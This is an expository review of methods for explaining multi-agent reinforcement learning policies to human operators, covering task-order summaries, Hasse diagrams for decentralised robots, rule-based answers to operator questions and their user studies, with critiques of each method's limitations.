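# Explaining the decisions of large multi-agent reinforcement-learning systems to human operators

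## Many learning agents and one human operator

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. Applications include warehouse robots, urban traffic control, autonomous driving and strategy games. The operator who supervises such a system may redirect the agents and is responsible for the result, but cannot interpret the neural networks that choose their actions. Research on explanation tries to turn the agents' behaviour into statements the operator can use.

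### Basic concepts

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a small example with three rescue robots on a grid, one flying robot and two ground robots. The flying robot and one ground robot must work together to rescue a victim, and both ground robots must work together to remove an obstacle. There is also a fire that any robot can fight, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

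The state is the whole situation at one moment, here the position of each robot and the tasks that remain. An action is what one robot does in one time step, such as moving to the next cell or starting a rescue. The reward is a number that follows an action. Here a robot receives a reward when it finishes a task, and robots that finish a task together each receive a portion. A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It may give a single action or a probability for each action, such as 90% for approaching the victim and 10% for waiting. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards during that run.

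The joint policy gives the actions of all the robots from the states of all the robots. In practice each robot often sees only part of the state, and it then helps to remember earlier observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines a local policy for each agent i, which maps the agent's own history hᵢ of actions and observations to its next action aᵢ. The joint policy is the set of these local policies:

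π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The probabilities multiply because each agent chooses its actions based only on its own history. Most work on explanation concerns the cooperative case, in which all agents share a single reward.

Training and execution can each be centralised or decentralised. With centralised training and execution, one controller uses every agent's information to choose every action, which requires fast and reliable communication. With decentralised training and execution, each agent learns separately, treating the others as part of the environment. According to Amato, the most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm uses information from all agents during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

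How the agents execute their policies matters more to the operator than how they learned them. A central controller holds one record of everything the team did. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies decentralised rescue robots that see one cell in each direction, share no clock and may not know what the others are doing. An operator who collects their separate records may be unable to tell whether one robot put out the fire before or after two others reached the victim.

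### Why size matters

A joint action is one choice of action for every agent at the same step. Three robots with five actions each have 5³ = 125 joint actions. The largest team in the 2022 tests by Boggess and colleagues had 19 agents, which with five actions each would have 5¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10¹³, joint actions. A person reviewing one per second would need about 600,000 years to review all the joint actions in a single state. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

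Longer tasks make the policy even larger. Amato counts (|O|ᴴ − 1) / (|O| − 1) possible observation histories for an agent that can receive |O| different observations in a task lasting H steps. With ten possible observations and twenty steps, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ histories, and the policy has to supply an action for each.

Trained agents meet only a small share of these situations, so a description need not cover them all, but the number they do meet is still large. For the three rescue robots, Boggess and colleagues replaced the exact states with six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. The simplified policy still had 63 reachable states and 577 transitions between them, and the team considered a description with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people to understand.

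A log of the agents' actions grows much more slowly, in proportion to the number of agents and steps. Nineteen agents over 200 steps produce 3,800 actions. Someone investigating an accident could read that in a day, but an operator cannot read it while the agents are working. The log also covers only one episode, and the same policies may produce a different order of events in the next.

### Policy, preference and objective

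An operator may want to know what the agents do, what they favour when goals conflict, or what they are trying to bring about. "The flying robot approaches any victim it detects" describes the policy. "When a victim and a fire both need attention, the team goes to the victim" describes a preference, which an operator can learn only from situations where the team could not do both at once. "The team is trying to clear a route for the ground robots" describes an objective, which should also help the operator predict what the robots will do if the usual route closes. Words such as "prefer" and "try" refer here only to regularities in behaviour.

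Even the designer who wrote the reward may not know the agents' preferences and objectives. Suppose the reward gives one point for the victim and one for the fire, without ranking them. Most training methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, so the robots may learn to go first to whichever task is quicker, and the operator will see a preference that nobody chose. Giving ten points for the victim would make the intended order clearer, but training finds an approximate solution, so the robots may still behave differently in situations they rarely met during training. When the agents serve several parties with conflicting wishes, a single shared reward also does not settle whose wishes take priority in a particular case.

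There is experimental evidence that agents can learn group behavior that their individual objectives don't specify. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey. When a predator touched a prey, the predator gained one point and the prey lost one. Moving incurred a small penalty, as did touching the wall in a walled version of the area. No part of the reward concerned staying together, but the prey learned to herd. In an open area with predators, they aligned their headings and drew closer to one another. Without predators, they still aligned but did not draw closer, and inside walls they swirled.

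Mi and colleagues wanted to find out where the prey were heading, so they placed a virtual prey, invisible to the real agents, at each point of the area. They fed the policy network what a prey would observe at each point and mapped its turning response. The real prey gathered along a line visible in this map, the boundary between the regions closest to different predators (the edges of a Voronoi diagram). Prey that left the line soon returned to it. Someone who knew only the reward could correctly say that the prey avoid contact, but would have had trouble predicting where they would gather.

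Mi and colleagues interpret the line as the destination the prey seek, but the map supports only a weaker conclusion. A prey that always turned away from the nearest predator would also tend to end up midway between two of them, even if the line played no part in its choice. Observed behaviour may therefore not be enough to identify the prey's objective, which the reward also leaves open.

The gap is narrower in some tasks. In a second experiment, the same researchers had robots fill a target shape, either a star or the letter B. The reward required each robot to be inside the shape, avoid collisions and move towards empty areas. At first, the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to the empty centre. As the centre filled, the highest values moved to the edge. The inferred aim here is close to what the designers wrote down. An operator would need a test like this one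 to know whether the gap is wide or narrow in their own task.

### Three scales of explanation

Any statement about the agents covers a number of agents, a length of time and an area. These are the three scales of an explanation, and its granularity is how fine the units are on each. Suppose the flying robot and ground robot 2 rescue the victim at step 14 of a 60-step episode, in the third cell of the top row. The table varies one scale at a time for this example.

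| Scale | Fine | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | The flying robot and ground robot 2 each took the rescue action. | The team rescued the victim. |
| Length of time | The two robots rescued the victim at step 14. | The two robots found and rescued the victim in the first third of the episode. |
| Extent of space | The rescue took place in the third cell of the top row. | The rescue took place in the northern half of the area. |

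Each coarse version omits something an operator might need. "The team" leaves out the fact that ground robot 1 took no part and was free for other work. "The first third of the episode" would still be accurate if ground robot 2 had waited ten steps beside the victim for the flying robot. A medical crew would not know where to go from "the northern half" alone.

Besides being numerous, fine-grained statements can miss patterns that involve several agents or develop over time. In the experiment by Mi and colleagues, a single prey has a heading, but alignment is a relation among several prey, and drawing together takes time to observe. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *MEASE* that examining individual decisions in isolation cannot reveal a coordination strategy. Their method lets the user adjust both the time interval and the number of agents that must share an action before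 it enters the explanation. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, claim more cautiously that a system's behaviour "cannot always be inferred from examining individual agents alone".

An explanation can be fine on one scale, such as time, and coarse on another, such as the number of robots. A maintenance engineer may want to know what one robot did over a whole week, while an operator facing a near-collision may want to know what every robot in one corridor did during two seconds.

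### Summaries, single decisions and network internals

A policy summary describes how the agents generally behave, for instance which robots usually handle which tasks. An explanation of a single decision is narrower. For example, the ground robots might not be removing the obstacle now because only one of them has reached it. A summary can describe the usual behavior accurately and still not explain an unusual decision. Boggess and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. They intend summaries to help people plan their own work around the order of the agents' tasks, and answers to specific questions to help people find faults and correct mistaken ideas about the agents.

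Both kinds of statement can come from trajectories alone. Such methods do not examine the inside of the network, so they also work on agents trained by different algorithms. Other researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, or alter its internal activity and observe how the chosen action changes. This work can identify causes that trajectories do not show, but its findings are about parts of a network, and someone still has to translate them into terms like "victim" and "obstacle".

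Some methods fall between these approaches by varying the network's inputs and measuring its outputs. Mi and colleagues used SHAP, a technique that assigns each input feature a positive or negative share of the network's output, then retrained the agents without particular features to see whether the collective behaviour collapsed. The retraining matters because a feature can account for much of one output without being necessary for the herd to form.

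Researchers also distinguish post-hoc explanations, which are made after training, from policies designed to be readable, such as a short list of rules. Publishing a network's weights provides what Woodgate and colleagues call transparency, meaning that information is available to an observer, but it provides neither an explanation nor a readable policy. They define interpretability as the extent to which that observer can understand the system, while explainability concerns the reasons for what the system does.

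### How much of the field concerns single agents

Most of the literature on explaining reinforcement learning assumes one agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain: an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. The survey's formal framework covers one agent, and its background briefly presents multi-agent learning as an extension. The survey includes a few multi-agent methods but places them in categories designed for one agent.

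The survey counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. Saulières suggests that researchers inherited this emphasis from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where researchers explain either a single output or the whole model. The shortage of work on sequences is a problem for teams, because cooperation, such as waiting for a partner or clearing a path for one, happens over time. Evidence about users is also limited. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field, 55 included a user study, and 55 compared their explanations with those of another method.

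Several researchers say that work on explaining AI decisions has neglected multi-agent systems. Boggess, in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, says that most work concerns single agents and that centralised and decentralised teams both need several types of explanation. Woodgate and colleagues find that earlier research on transparency and explanation mostly examines a single encounter between one person and one AI system. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, attribute the neglect partly to the complexity of interpreting many agents over time and partly to a lack of tools.

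*From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a recent survey of cooperative teams, arranges methods in four levels: individual behaviour, interaction, team strategy and the performance of the whole system. It presents these levels as a response to the lack of a unified framework. They are organised by the scale of the group of agents, whereas Saulières's categories are organised roughly by timescale. Woodgate and colleagues' four dimensions of understanding include time and the difference between individuals and groups, but not space.

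Some methods for explaining whole policies have been applied to teams of agents. Boggess and colleagues had already summarised centralised policies for up to 19 agents when Mi and colleagues wrote that such methods are restricted to small single-agent environments because of their computational cost. Boggess and colleagues' 2026 work covered decentralised teams of up to nine agents and problems of up to 19 tasks. These teams are still small compared with the largest that researchers have trained. In one experiment that Mi and colleagues cite, multi-agent reinforcement learning controlled 200 laser-driven microrobots as they moved cargo together.

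## Summarising which agents do which tasks, and in what order

An operator who plans their own work around a team of agents needs to know which agents will do which tasks, and in what order. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues published a method of summarising this when the agents have a joint policy and a shared record of events. Their 2026 method does the same when the agents act separately.

Saulières describes other policy summaries for single agents. Some show the user a few informative stretches of behaviour, and others list critical states, meaning those that strongly affect what the agent does. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati summarise a policy as a set of landmarks on the way to the goal, and fix the order of only some of them. A summary for a team also has to show who took part in each task and who worked together.

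### Feature predicates and abstract states

In the 2022 method, the user first chooses feature predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a single agent's state. The example with three rescue robots has six predicates. For each of the three tasks (victim, obstacle and fire), one predicate is true when the robot detects the task and another is true when the robot has completed it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell.

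The six answers form a code of six binary digits, which is the robot's abstract state. Exact states with the same answers share a code, so a robot's position matters only if it changes an answer. Each robot has 2⁶ = 64 codes, so three robots have 64³ = 262,144 combinations, or joint abstract states. The trained robots reached 63 of them, about one in 4,000. Some combinations are impossible, since a robot cannot stand next to two tasks at opposite ends of the grid, and trained robots reach few of the others.

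The choice of predicates determines what a summary can mention. If no predicate concerns battery charge, a robot with a full battery and a robot about to stop have the same abstract state. Adding one would separate them but multiply the number of possible joint states by eight, a factor of two for each of the three robots. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) used coarser predicates, which recorded only which robot had completed which task. A three-robot rescue mission then produced 28 abstract states and 127 transitions, compared with 63 and 577 in the 2022 example. The coarser states did not include what a robot had detected before it acted.

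To build the graph, the researchers run the trained policy and record each step as an exact state, a joint action and the next exact state. They then replace the exact states with their abstract versions, count how often each transition occurs, and convert the counts to proportions, which serve as transition probabilities. If the robots left an abstract state 50 times, and a certain action led to a certain next state 20 of those times, that transition would have a probability of 0.4.

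Converting transition counts to probabilities depends on which total the counts are divided by, and *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not specify this. The 2023 paper defines the probability of the next state given both the current state and the joint action, which leaves out how often the policy chooses that action. Suppose a team chooses action A in 5% of its visits to a state, always with the same result, and action B in the other 95%, with two equally likely results. Under the 2023 definition, A's transition has probability 1 and each of B's has 0.5. To measure what the team usually does, the counts must instead be divided by all visits to the state, which gives 0.05 for A's transition and 0.475 for each of B's.

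### The most probable path

To obtain a summary short enough to read, Boggess and colleagues extract a single path from the graph. The path runs from the initial state to a state in which all tasks are complete, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Finding the largest product is the same as finding the smallest sum if each transition from s to s′ under joint action a receives the weight

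e(s, a, s′) = −log T(s, a, s′)

where T is the transition probability. Two transitions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 have weights of about 0.693 and 0.223. Their sum, about 0.916, is the weight of a single transition with probability 0.4.

The problem is now the same as finding the shortest route on a road map. Dijkstra's algorithm solves it by repeatedly extending the shortest route found so far, which works because no weight is negative. Its running time grows at most with the square of the number of abstract states.

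In the three-robot example, the most probable path has eight states. The summary keeps only the three in which a robot completes a task.

| Robot | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robot | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

If two robots have the same task in the same column, they worked together. This assumes that cooperating robots finish a task at the same time step and each receive part of the reward. The columns show the order of events but not their timing, so a long wait between two steps would not be visible.

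Boggess and colleagues tested the method on teams of up to five rescue robots, nine agents collecting food and 19 warehouse robots. Every summary took less than a second on a laptop. However, the plan for the 19 warehouse robots was short. Their chart had 19 rows and two columns, while the chart for four rescue robots had four rows and four columns. Their graph was also smaller, with 114 abstract states compared with 732 for the four rescue robots. The warehouse test therefore shows that the method can handle many agents, but provides little evidence about long sequences of tasks.

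### What "sound" means

Boggess and colleagues call their graph sound because every transition in it corresponds to at least one decision sampled from the policy. They also call the summary sound because it comes from the graph. This guarantee rules out invented single steps, but it is weaker than "sound" usually implies.

A path can consist entirely of sampled transitions and still describe something that never happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ground robot goes from the obstacle to the victim in half of all episodes and from the fire to the obstacle in the other half. It detects nothing between the two places, so both kinds of episode pass through the same abstract state. From that state, the robot goes to the victim half the time and to the obstacle half the time. The graph therefore gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to passing the obstacle, moving away and returning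 to it, which the robot never did. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the next step depends only on the current abstract state, and merging exact states can make that assumption false.

The graph can also omit real behaviour because it is built from samples, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. They draw further samples when a user asks about a plan that the graph does not contain. A sound summary could still omit a rare but dangerous sequence that did not occur during sampling.

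Even if the graph were exact, its most probable path could still have a low probability. The path for five rescue robots had 24 states. If each of its 23 transitions had a probability of 0.9, the path's probability would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. This matters if the other paths differ in which robots do which tasks or in what order, as they may.

The numbers in the following example are also invented. A team goes to the victim first in 30% of episodes. The most common sequence starts this way and continues through six more transitions, each with a probability of 0.95. In the other 70% of episodes, the team goes to the obstacle first, in seven equally common variants that differ in which robot moves when.

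- The best path that starts with the victim has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.22.
- Each path that starts with the obstacle has a probability of at most 0.7 / 7 = 0.10.

Dijkstra's algorithm returns the path that starts with the victim. The operator would read that the team rescues the victim first, although the team starts with the obstacle more than twice as often.

Hidden Markov models, in which an unseen sequence of states produces the observed data, have a path/labelling problem. *More accurate recombination prediction in HIV-1 using a robust decoding algorithm* describes it for genetic sequences. Many improbable paths can give a sequence the same labels, and their combined probability can make those labels more probable than the labels from the single best path. *New decoding algorithms for Hidden Markov Models using distance measures on labellings* reports that, for a long sequence,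 the best path is very unlikely to be entirely correct. The same problem arises in a team summary, where the order of tasks corresponds to the labels.

Engineers who verify probabilistic systems also search for most probable paths. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) wanted to show why a system exceeds a permitted probability of failure. They used a shortest-path search to find the most probable failing path, but its probability was often far below the limit, so they added more paths until the total exceeded it. The number of paths could become enormous, so they used a more compact notation for the whole set.

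A simpler remedy for task summaries is to show how often each task order occurred. The sampled episodes already contain the order in which the team completed its tasks, so software can count the orders and display the share of episodes beside each one. An operator who reads "victim first, in 30 of 100 episodes" has a reason to prepare for another order.

### Charts compared with animations

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues tested their charts on 116 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant answered two questions using charts and two using animations of the same most probable path. The tasks took place on grids of 3 by 6 and 6 by 6 cells. One question asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle and offered every combination of three robots as an answer.

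Participants answered an average of 1.8 of the two questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations. The researchers report a paired test with 462 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, but a paired test on 116 people would have 115. The reported figure fits an analysis that treated all 464 answers as independent. Treating them that way overstates the certainty of the result, though the difference itself is large.

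Both formats showed the same path, so the study compares two ways of presenting it and does not test whether the path represents the policy. A single run also cannot fully answer the question about required robots. A chart shows which robots removed the obstacle together, but another pair might have been able to do it. Of seven ratings, including satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the charts. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the movement in the animations even though they took longer to watch.

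### Agents without a shared clock

The 2022 method needs the state of every agent at each step, which the separate records of decentralised agents do not provide. One option is to summarise each agent separately and put the summaries side by side, but Boggess warns that combining partial records can produce behaviour that does not exist.

For example, suppose a flying robot always rescues a victim with the help of one of three ground robots, and each ground robot helps in a third of the episodes. Each ground robot's most common sequence then leaves out the rescue, because the robot does something else two thirds of the time. Together, the four robots' most common sequences show the flying robot rescuing the victim alone, even though a ground robot always helps.

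The 2026 method avoids this by combining the agents' records from the same episode. Boggess and colleagues use a Hasse diagram, which represents a partial order, one that orders some pairs of tasks but not others. Each node is a task labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second.

The algorithm first extracts each agent's sequence of completed tasks from its rewards and changes of state. It then goes through the agents one at a time. If a task already has a node, the algorithm adds the agent's name to it. Otherwise, it creates a new node. An arrow connects each task to the agent's previous task, or to an empty start node if there was none. The table applies these steps to the earlier rescue plan, now with a separate record for each robot.

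| Robot | Its record | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flying robot | Victim, fire | Nodes for victim and fire; arrows start → victim and victim → fire |
| Ground robot 1 | Obstacle | Node for obstacle; arrow start → obstacle |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim, obstacle | Its name on both nodes; arrow victim → obstacle |

Finally, the algorithm removes redundant arrows. The arrow from the start to the obstacle is redundant because the route through the victim already puts the obstacle after the start. In the finished diagram, one arrow labelled with the flying robot and ground robot 2 leads from the start to the victim. From there, an arrow labelled with both ground robots leads to the obstacle, and an arrow labelled with the flying robot leads to the fire.

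The earlier chart put the obstacle before the fire, but the diagram does not show which came first because no robot worked on both. Boggess and colleagues describe such branches as representing nondeterminism in the order of tasks. In this example, however, the obstacle had to be dealt with first because it blocked the way to the fire. A missing arrow means that the order cannot be determined from the records. An operator who reads it as "either order is possible" could send someone towards a fire that nobody can reach yet.

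### Correct and complete diagrams

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are correct and complete, and they define both terms for one agent at a time. A diagram is correct if, on every path through it, each agent's tasks appear in the same order as in that agent's record. It is complete if, for every agent, there is at least one path on which that agent's tasks match its full record exactly.

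In the rescue diagram, the path from the victim to the obstacle contains the full record of ground robot 2. The victim is the flying robot's only task on that path, which agrees with its record. The flying robot's full record appears on the path from the victim to the fire. Completeness holds in general because the algorithm draws an arrow between each pair of consecutive tasks in a record, and removes an arrow only if another route connects the same two tasks. Correctness holds because a path that reversed two of an agent's tasks would contradict the arrows from that agent's record.

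These definitions do not require the diagram to show the order of tasks done by different agents. If robots never share a task, a separate list for each robot is both correct and complete. The proof also covers only the episode that produced the records, so a correct and complete diagram may describe a run that the same policies will rarely repeat.

The method assumes that agents finish a shared task at the same moment. Suppose two robots each do half of a repair. The first finishes its half at 12:00 and goes to charge at 12:10. The second fetches a tool at 12:30 and finishes its half at 13:00. With a single node for the repair, the diagram puts fetching the tool before the repair and charging after it, so it wrongly shows the second robot fetching the tool before the first goes to charge.

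The records must also use the same name for the same task, and a task name may occur only once per episode. The algorithm creates one node per name, so a robot that inspects a door, moves a box and inspects the door again would produce one arrow from the inspection to the move and another back. A Hasse diagram cannot contain this loop, because the tasks in it have no consistent order. Numbering the inspections would solve the problem for one robot, but with several robots the software would also need data on which inspections they did together.

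### How small the summaries are

Boggess and colleagues compared their diagrams with side-by-side graphs, one per agent, that they adapted from a single-agent method. The table shows the largest setting in each of four simulated environments. In the door-opening task, agents stand on pressure plates to let others through.

| Task | Agents | Tasks to complete | Hasse diagram: nodes / arrows | Side-by-side graphs: nodes / arrows |
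|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 / 7.88 | 534 / 525 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 10 / 10.83 | 723 / 714 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 / 19 | 1,274 / 1,270 |
| Door opening | 7 | 6 | 7 / 6 | 265 / 258 |

The Hasse diagrams are smaller largely because each one covers a single episode, while the side-by-side graphs include every task sequence from 100 episodes. For search and rescue, 100 Hasse diagrams would have 800 nodes in total, more than the 534 in the graphs.

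The number of arrows in a diagram roughly indicates how much coordination it contains. In the warehouse diagram, which has 20 nodes and 19 arrows, every task has exactly one immediate predecessor, so no task brings together two lines of work. The diagram is close to four separate lists and shows the operator little of how the robots' work fits together.

The algorithm processed 100 episodes in less than a second in every environment. Its worst-case running time has one term proportional to the number of agents and another that grows with the fourth power of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks could take up to 10,000 times as long. When Boggess and colleagues trained each agent independently, training failed to converge in the larger food-collection and warehouse settings, so they reported results for five agents with five tasks and three agents with four tasks instead.

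### One hundred episodes, one hundred diagrams

Decentralised policies can produce different diagrams in different episodes. Boggess and colleagues propose simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent, to describe what a team may do in future. In search and rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, however, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was the most frequent.

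The number of possible diagrams is probably much larger than 100. If there were only 1,000, all equally likely, the chance of drawing 100 without a repeat would be below 1%, and lower still if some were more likely than others. Simulating a few hundred more episodes would therefore be unlikely to reveal one dominant plan.

Boggess and colleagues note that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows, and interpret this as a sign of regular structure. But the number of arrows is a weak measure of similarity, because two diagrams with eight arrows each can show the same victim assigned to different robots or the same two tasks in opposite orders. An operator would need to know about both differences.

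Counting the facts an operator needs may be a more useful way to combine the episodes than building a complete plan. Statements such as "the team removed the obstacle before rescuing the victim in 93 of 100 episodes" or "robot 4 helped with the rescue in 71" would remain informative even if no two diagrams matched. For decentralised teams, the first kind of count would need a third category for episodes in which the records do not establish the order. Replacing the names of individual robots with their types would also merge diagrams that differ only in which of several identical robots did a task, but the operator would no longer know which robot to expect.

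### The user study

Twenty people with an average age of about 23 took part in the study of the 2026 summaries. Each answered six questions using the summaries and six using the side-by-side graphs, which highlighted each robot's most likely sequence. Participants had to judge whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to do so, and whether one task must always come before another.

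The interface showed participants the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, with their observed frequencies, and marked the most likely plan in red. It presented each plan as a table of robots and tasks with a list of rules about task order, rather than as a Hasse diagram.

Participants answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs, a significant difference in a paired test (t(19) = 4.2, p ≤ 0.01). Response times were similar. Boggess and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the new summaries show cooperation, which users of the side-by-side graphs had to work out by comparing robots. The format may also have helped, since the new summaries used tables and written rules instead of large graphs. Separating the two effects would require testing the same information in both formats.

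Of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04). Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a preference. Participants gave their ratings after learning how many questions they had answered correctly, but higher scores did not lead to clearly higher ratings for satisfaction or trust.

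An average of 4.25 correct answers also means that nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Three plans cannot show whether one task must *always* come before another unless they cover everything the team does. With nine robots and seven tasks, the three displayed plans would cover three of the 100 sampled episodes.

### Summaries of nearby robots

An operator in the field may care only about the robots in the same building. Boggess and colleagues allow for this by building the diagram only from the records of selected agents and, optionally, selected tasks. The summary is smaller, but leaving out a robot can remove information about the robots that remain.

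Suppose the operator of the three rescue robots leaves out ground robot 2 because it is far away. The flying robot's record still contains the victim and then the fire, and ground robot 1's record contains the obstacle. The new diagram has one arrow from the start to the victim, one from the victim to the fire, and one from the start to the obstacle. The rescue is now labelled with only the flying robot's name, so the flying robot appears to have worked alone. The diagram also no longer shows that the victim came before the obstacle, because only ground robot 2 worked on both.

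Building the full diagram first and then hiding parts of it would avoid both errors. The software could keep the names of distant partners on any task that involves a nearby robot, and keep an arrow between two visible tasks if they are connected through hidden ones. The full diagram requires the records of distant robots, which may not be available when communication is poor. The operator would also have to decide when a robot counts as nearby, since ground robot 2 may be far away now but may have been beside the victim earlier in the episode.

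## Answering an operator's questions about when, why not and what next

An operator may also ask questions that a summary does not answer, such as when the flying robot rescues a victim, why two ground robots are not removing an obstacle, or what the team will do next. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented a system that lets a robot describe its policy and answer questions like these. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues adapted the approach to teams with a joint policy. Their software starts from the same abstract states as their summaries and puts its answers into fixed sentence templates.

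### "When" questions

To answer "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?", the software sorts the sampled abstract states into targets, where the team ever attempts the rescue, and non-targets, where it never does. It writes each state as a Boolean vector, with 1 for each true predicate and 0 for each false one. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method of simplifying logical formulas, then finds a shortest formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

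The following example has three predicates. F is true when the flying robot detects the victim, and G1 and G2 are true when ground robots 1 and 2, respectively, detect it. A rescue needs the flying robot and at least one ground robot.

| F | G1 | G2 | Does the team rescue the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
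| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The targets are 101, 110 and 111. The algorithm merges any two codes that differ in a single digit and replaces that digit with a dash. Codes 101 and 111 become 1–1, and 110 and 111 become 11–. No further merging is possible. Only 1–1 covers 101, and only 11– covers 110, so the formula needs both:

(F and G1) or (F and G2)

In words, the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and so does ground robot 1 or ground robot 2.

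In this example, the robots reached all eight combinations. A combination they never reached is neither a target nor a non-target, and the algorithm may treat it either way to shorten the formula. Suppose the flying robot never found the victim alone during sampling, so 100 is missing from the table. F alone would then separate the targets from the non-targets, and the answer would become "The flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim." This is true of every sampled state but leaves out the need for a ground robot.

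Such gaps are normal, since trained robots reach only a small share of the possible joint abstract states. Many short formulas will fit so few states by coincidence. This may be why the single-robot method, applied unchanged to the team, gave a strange answer to the rescue question. According to that answer, the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle.

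The answers also omit how often the team takes an action in a given state. A state counts as a target whether the team attempts the rescue on every visit or on one visit in a hundred.

### "Why not" and "what" questions

A "why not" question compares what happened with what the operator expected. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's argument that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". An operator who asks why a vehicle took road A is asking why it took that road rather than another route, and the answer may be that the other route takes longer.

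For a team, the software compares the current state with states in which the agents did act as expected. If an operator asks why ground robots 1 and 2 are not removing the obstacle, the current state is the only target, and the states in which they do remove it are the non-targets. The formula then describes a condition that holds in the current state but never holds when the robots remove the obstacle.

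The shortest such formula is not always the most useful. Suppose two ground robots remove an obstacle only when both detect it, and neither currently does. With one digit per robot, the current state is 00 and the successful state is 11. Either digit alone distinguishes these states, so the shortest formula would mention only one robot. An operator who moved only that robot into place would find the obstacle still there. Boggess and colleagues list both missing detections in a sample answer from their user study.

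The software can answer "What does the flying robot do when it detects the victim?" without a formula. It finds the sampled states in which the predicate for detecting the victim is true and collects the robot's actions there. The unprocessed answer is that the robot can rescue the victim, move or wait. The improved version considers only the actions that someone has marked as relevant to the predicate and reports the most frequent, here the rescue. But if the rescue is the only action marked as relevant, the answer will be "most likely to rescue the victim" even when the robot usually waits in those states.

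### Filtering for relevance

For "when" and "why not" questions, the number of Boolean variables, n, is the number of agents times the number of predicates. The worst-case running time of the Quine-McCluskey algorithm grows in proportion to 3ⁿ / ln n. With three robots and six predicates, n is 18 and this expression is about 134 million. Keeping only the two predicates that concern the victim leaves six variables and reduces the expression to about 407.

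Boggess and colleagues therefore filter the states before searching for a formula. For each action, someone lists the relevant agents, the relevant predicates and the combinations of actions that the task requires. For the rescue, the list contains all three robots, the two victim predicates and two combinations, in which the flying robot acts with ground robot 1 or ground robot 2. A state is a target only if the team carries out one of these combinations there.

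The table compares answers to "when" questions with and without the filter. Searches that took more than an hour timed out.

| Task | Agents | Without filter: clauses / time | With filter: clauses / time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 4 / 0.07 s | 4 / 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | Timed out | 10 / 0.07 s |
| Food collection | 4 | 10 / 3.6 s | 2 / 0.001 s |
| Food collection | 9 | Timed out | 2 / 0.2 s |
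| Warehouse | 4 | 12 / 3.3 s | 5 / 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | Timed out | 7 / 3.9 s |

The filter made it possible to answer questions about 19 robots in seconds, but it did not shorten every answer. For three rescue robots, the "when" answer had four clauses with or without the filter, and the "why not" answer grew from one clause to two. The filter's main benefit in this case was that the answers included the robots' cooperation, which the unfiltered answers left out.

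The disadvantage is that someone has to know in advance what could matter. This is reasonable to expect for physical requirements, such as a load that takes two robots to lift, but harder for habits that the agents acquired in training. Suppose the flying robot abandons the victim whenever it detects the fire, which nobody intended. If the filter removes the fire predicate, a state in which the robot rescues the victim and one in which it leaves can have the same code. No formula can then separate the two states, and the published procedure has no step for handling this conflict, so the operator would not learn that the robot leaves because of the fire.

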